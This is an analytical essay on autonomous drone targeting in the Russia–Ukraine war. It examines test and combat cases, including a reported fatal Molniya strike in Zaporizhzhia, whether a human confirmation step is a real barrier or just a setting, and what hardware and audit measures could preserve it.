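Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, also left the final choice of targets to operators, although the drones' software could prioritise them. Parked aircraft should be among the easier targets to leave to software, since they stand still and few civilians are nearby. Ukraine may have kept the operators because it valued their judgment, or because it didn't trust the software with such an important attack.

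In January 2026, the Swedish company Scaleout Systems let its software choose the target in a trial on a test range. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site summarising TechRadar's account, describes a small BAE Systems drone, ALMA, flying over snow with Scaleout's software on board. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission's limits and pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout and did not intervene.

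*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) adds in its headline that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (Downing, 2026) says the drones need "no human input and zero external comms". That may describe what the software can do, but in the test people had set the limits and the communications link stayed up.

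People chose the area but not the vehicle, so under the American glossary the drone selected the target. If a pilot had been required to accept the top-ranked object first, the flight would have been an ordinary click-to-confirm strike. The test shows that this step is technically easy to leave out in good conditions. But it took place on a closed range with a handful of objects, so it is poor evidence of what the software would do on a road with buses.

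### Drones with nobody to click

Russia seems to have built drones whose targets no operator could confirm, because the drones have no communication link. In February 2025 it deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence calls an autonomous loitering munition (a drone that searches for something to attack). According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need.

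The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes a Russian drone, probably of the same type, that reportedly chose its own targets and needed nobody's approval to strike. The drones flew in groups of up to six, with wings of different colours so that they could recognise one another, and Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day.

A missing radio is good evidence that nobody approved a target in flight. It is weaker evidence that the software chose a target, because a drone without a radio link could fly to a fixed point. The case for machine selection rests on the recognition software and on how the drones behaved.

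The evidence is fuller for the Molniya, a simpler Russian strike drone that now has a version with AI. The New York Times reported on 24 August 2026 that one of these had killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July. The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the article, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. In the wreckage of these drones, investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for an operator's link. The computer in the drone that killed the three was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could look at its stored pictures of the terrain and at code that they said showed what it had been trained to attack.

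On this account, an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, and the software then picks an object there, such as a propane tank. The drone never reached the tanks. According to The Insider, it failed to get around a building near the station and exploded close by.

The three deaths are not in doubt, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own. It denied selling the part in Russia and said it can't trace every part that resellers pass on. Times reporters saw the wreckage of two of the drones, but Meduza notes that the article doesn't show the drone that killed the three. The reading of the code and the conclusion that no operator was involved come from Ukrainian officials and experts. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully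 autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any response from Russia.

Even if the account is right in every detail, people chose to attack a petrol station in a city, and the software selected what to hit once the drone arrived. Someone could argue that the station was the target and the tank only an aiming point, which would make the drone semi-autonomous despite having no link. That argument fails if the drone would have attacked any propane tank it came across on the way, and the published accounts do not establish whether it would have.

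An operator with a working picture might have seen people at the station and broken off the attack. But an operator with orders to burn the station might have carried on, so it's hard to tell whether a click would have saved anyone.

### The click as a barrier

On one reading of these cases, the click is still a substantial check, because rules, training and blame attach to it. Ukraine's defence ministry currently prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*.

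Developers often defend the same rule. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter killer drone* describes a British drone whose software identifies and tracks targets, but its makers insist that only an operator can order a strike. Software from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company whose drones divide up an attack among themselves, follows a similar rule. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, an operator orders strikes on targets marked in a reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission.

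The risk of blame gives commanders their own reason to keep the click. According to Small Wars Journal, they remain legally responsible for the systems they use, and once software selects the targets, it becomes harder to reconstruct who decided what and what they understood about the risks. A commander who drops the confirmation step has no operator to share that responsibility with.

The best evidence for this reading is that Ukraine, though fighting for its survival, apparently had a way to do without the click and made little use of it. Its engineers reportedly sent out ten drones in 2024 to attack whatever they found, which Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls a one-off. In 2025, CSIS found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

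A less flattering explanation for why crews kept confirming targets is that the software wasn't good enough. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from early 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw" in May 2025. If mistakes like these were the main reason for the click, crews will use it less as the software improves, even if nobody changes their mind about human judgment.

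### The click as a setting

The opposite reading is that the click is a policy choice that armies will drop under enough pressure, and several Ukrainians close to the work expect or want that. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. It adds that no deaths from those attacks have been reported. It isn't clear how these tests fit with the ministry's ban. UNITED24 Media writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so the ban may leave room for trials.

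According to *Line Crossed?*, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drone developer who described the 2024 test, wants the ban on fully autonomous targeting changed, though Kokhanovskyy's next system still needs people for the last step. The test illustrates what that step provides. The drones had no link and no video, and Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed." The crew had to fly other drones over afterwards to learn that the ten drones had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck.

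Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises the Ukrainian government, thinks Russia has overtaken Ukraine in AI-guided drones and that Ukraine will have to follow. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he says of drones that identify their own targets, "It's our future." In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he says he is sure that Russia will add AI to its long-range Shahed drones too.

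Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine. He argues that everyone is happy when the operator agrees with the software and both are right, but that when the operator disagrees and is right, it ultimately changes nothing.

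The second half of that seems wrong for click-to-confirm. An operator who rightly refuses a box on a plumber's van can save the plumber's life. The Navy's sonar operators rejected about three wrong marks in four, so such refusals can be common among trained people. The pressure Hoskins describes is real, but the click becomes worthless only if that pressure makes operators accept nearly every wrong box.

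Those sonar rates give a rough idea of what an army would gain and lose by removing the click. Suppose it had a drone for every box in the earlier example and its operators accepted 80% of the correct boxes and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Military vehicles hit | Other vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| Populated area, with the click | 56 | 24 |
| Populated area, without it | 70 | 95 |
| Near the front, with the click | 1,008 | 3 |
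| Near the front, without it | 1,260 | 10 |

Near the front, dropping the click destroys 252 more military vehicles and about 7 more non-military ones, so a commander could easily conclude that confirmation wastes drones. In the populated area, it destroys 14 more military vehicles and 71 more non-military ones.

The click also limits how many attacks an army can make at once, since somebody has to look at each target. Swarmer designed its software to manage up to 690 drones, although a typical mission uses three. No operator could judge hundreds of targets in the minutes a swarm would take to reach them, so an army that requires a click for each strike gives up more potential attacks as swarms grow.

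### How much jamming really demands

A lock already solves much of the jamming problem that supporters of autonomous targeting usually cite to justify it. Trench Art, a publication on military technology, reports that AI terminal guidance spread widely among Ukraine's short-range FPV drones in 2025 and reached its fixed-wing "middle strike" drones in 2026. In the earlier example, the operator had 20 seconds to confirm a truck before the jamming started. If the jammer had reached as far as the software could recognise the truck, the operator would have had no time.

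The pressure to remove the operator's click therefore comes mainly from region-wide jamming. Beskrestnov expects electronic warfare to eventually block satellite navigation across all of Russia, forcing Ukraine's long-range drones to find their targets another way. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground with stored pictures could reach a fixed target, such as a fuel depot, that a person had chosen before launch. This method isn't enough to hit a truck that may have moved. Without a link to an operator, the army must either leave the truck alone or let the software choose it.

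Another reason to do without a link is that it makes the drone harder to detect. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports Ukraine's first confirmed shoot-down of the autonomous Molniya and explains that such a drone gives off no radio signals. An army that keeps the click needs either a radio link, which the enemy can detect, or a fibre-optic cable, which limits the drone's range.

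Some weapons keep a person in charge only while the communications link lasts. Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that make the final selection within narrow limits set by people from systems that switch to autonomous operation when communications fail. The first kind is not new, since some anti-ship missiles can pick out particular vessels in a group. With the second kind, an enemy could remove the operator's approval by jamming the link, and crews trained to confirm every target would do so only on flights that were not jammed.

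### Making it harder to switch off

A physical limit would be the hardest to remove. A drone's warhead could stay unarmed until an operator sent a signal during the flight, and the drone could then complete its dive without a link. This would prevent attacks that nobody had ordered, but it wouldn't show that the operator had looked at the target before sending the signal. A less demanding option is to build the software without the ability to attack unconfirmed targets, so that a unit would need a new version from the manufacturer and couldn't enable it from a menu.

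Such limits work only if an army chooses to adopt them. Withholding hardware is unlikely to stop a determined government, because Jetson Orin computers are civilian parts for robots and cameras and are widely available from resellers.

In an army that wants this limit, any mode without confirmation should need separate approval from someone outside the unit that would use it. The Pentagon already sends weapons with such a mode to senior officials for review, but a drone that gains the mode in a later update could avoid review unless the update triggers a new one. Approval could also expire and cover only a named area, so that a setting allowed on an empty front would not carry over to a town. For now, armies will have to write these rules themselves, since governments failed to agree in November 2026 to negotiate a treaty.

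An audit would show whether crews follow the rules. The records have to be kept on the ground, because the drone destroys itself. If a unit's ground stations recorded 60 targets that operators had confirmed or marked, but footage from other drones showed 66 strikes, at least six drones would have attacked something nobody had chosen. The auditors would also need to know which software version each drone carried and who last changed its settings.

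Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether a drone required confirmation. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the Zaporizhzhia drones had no operator largely because they had no antennas. The wreckage of a drone with an antenna would look the same whether or not it had flown with confirmation. Investigators would have to read the settings from whatever was left of the computer, and the computer from the petrol station attack happened to be unencrypted.
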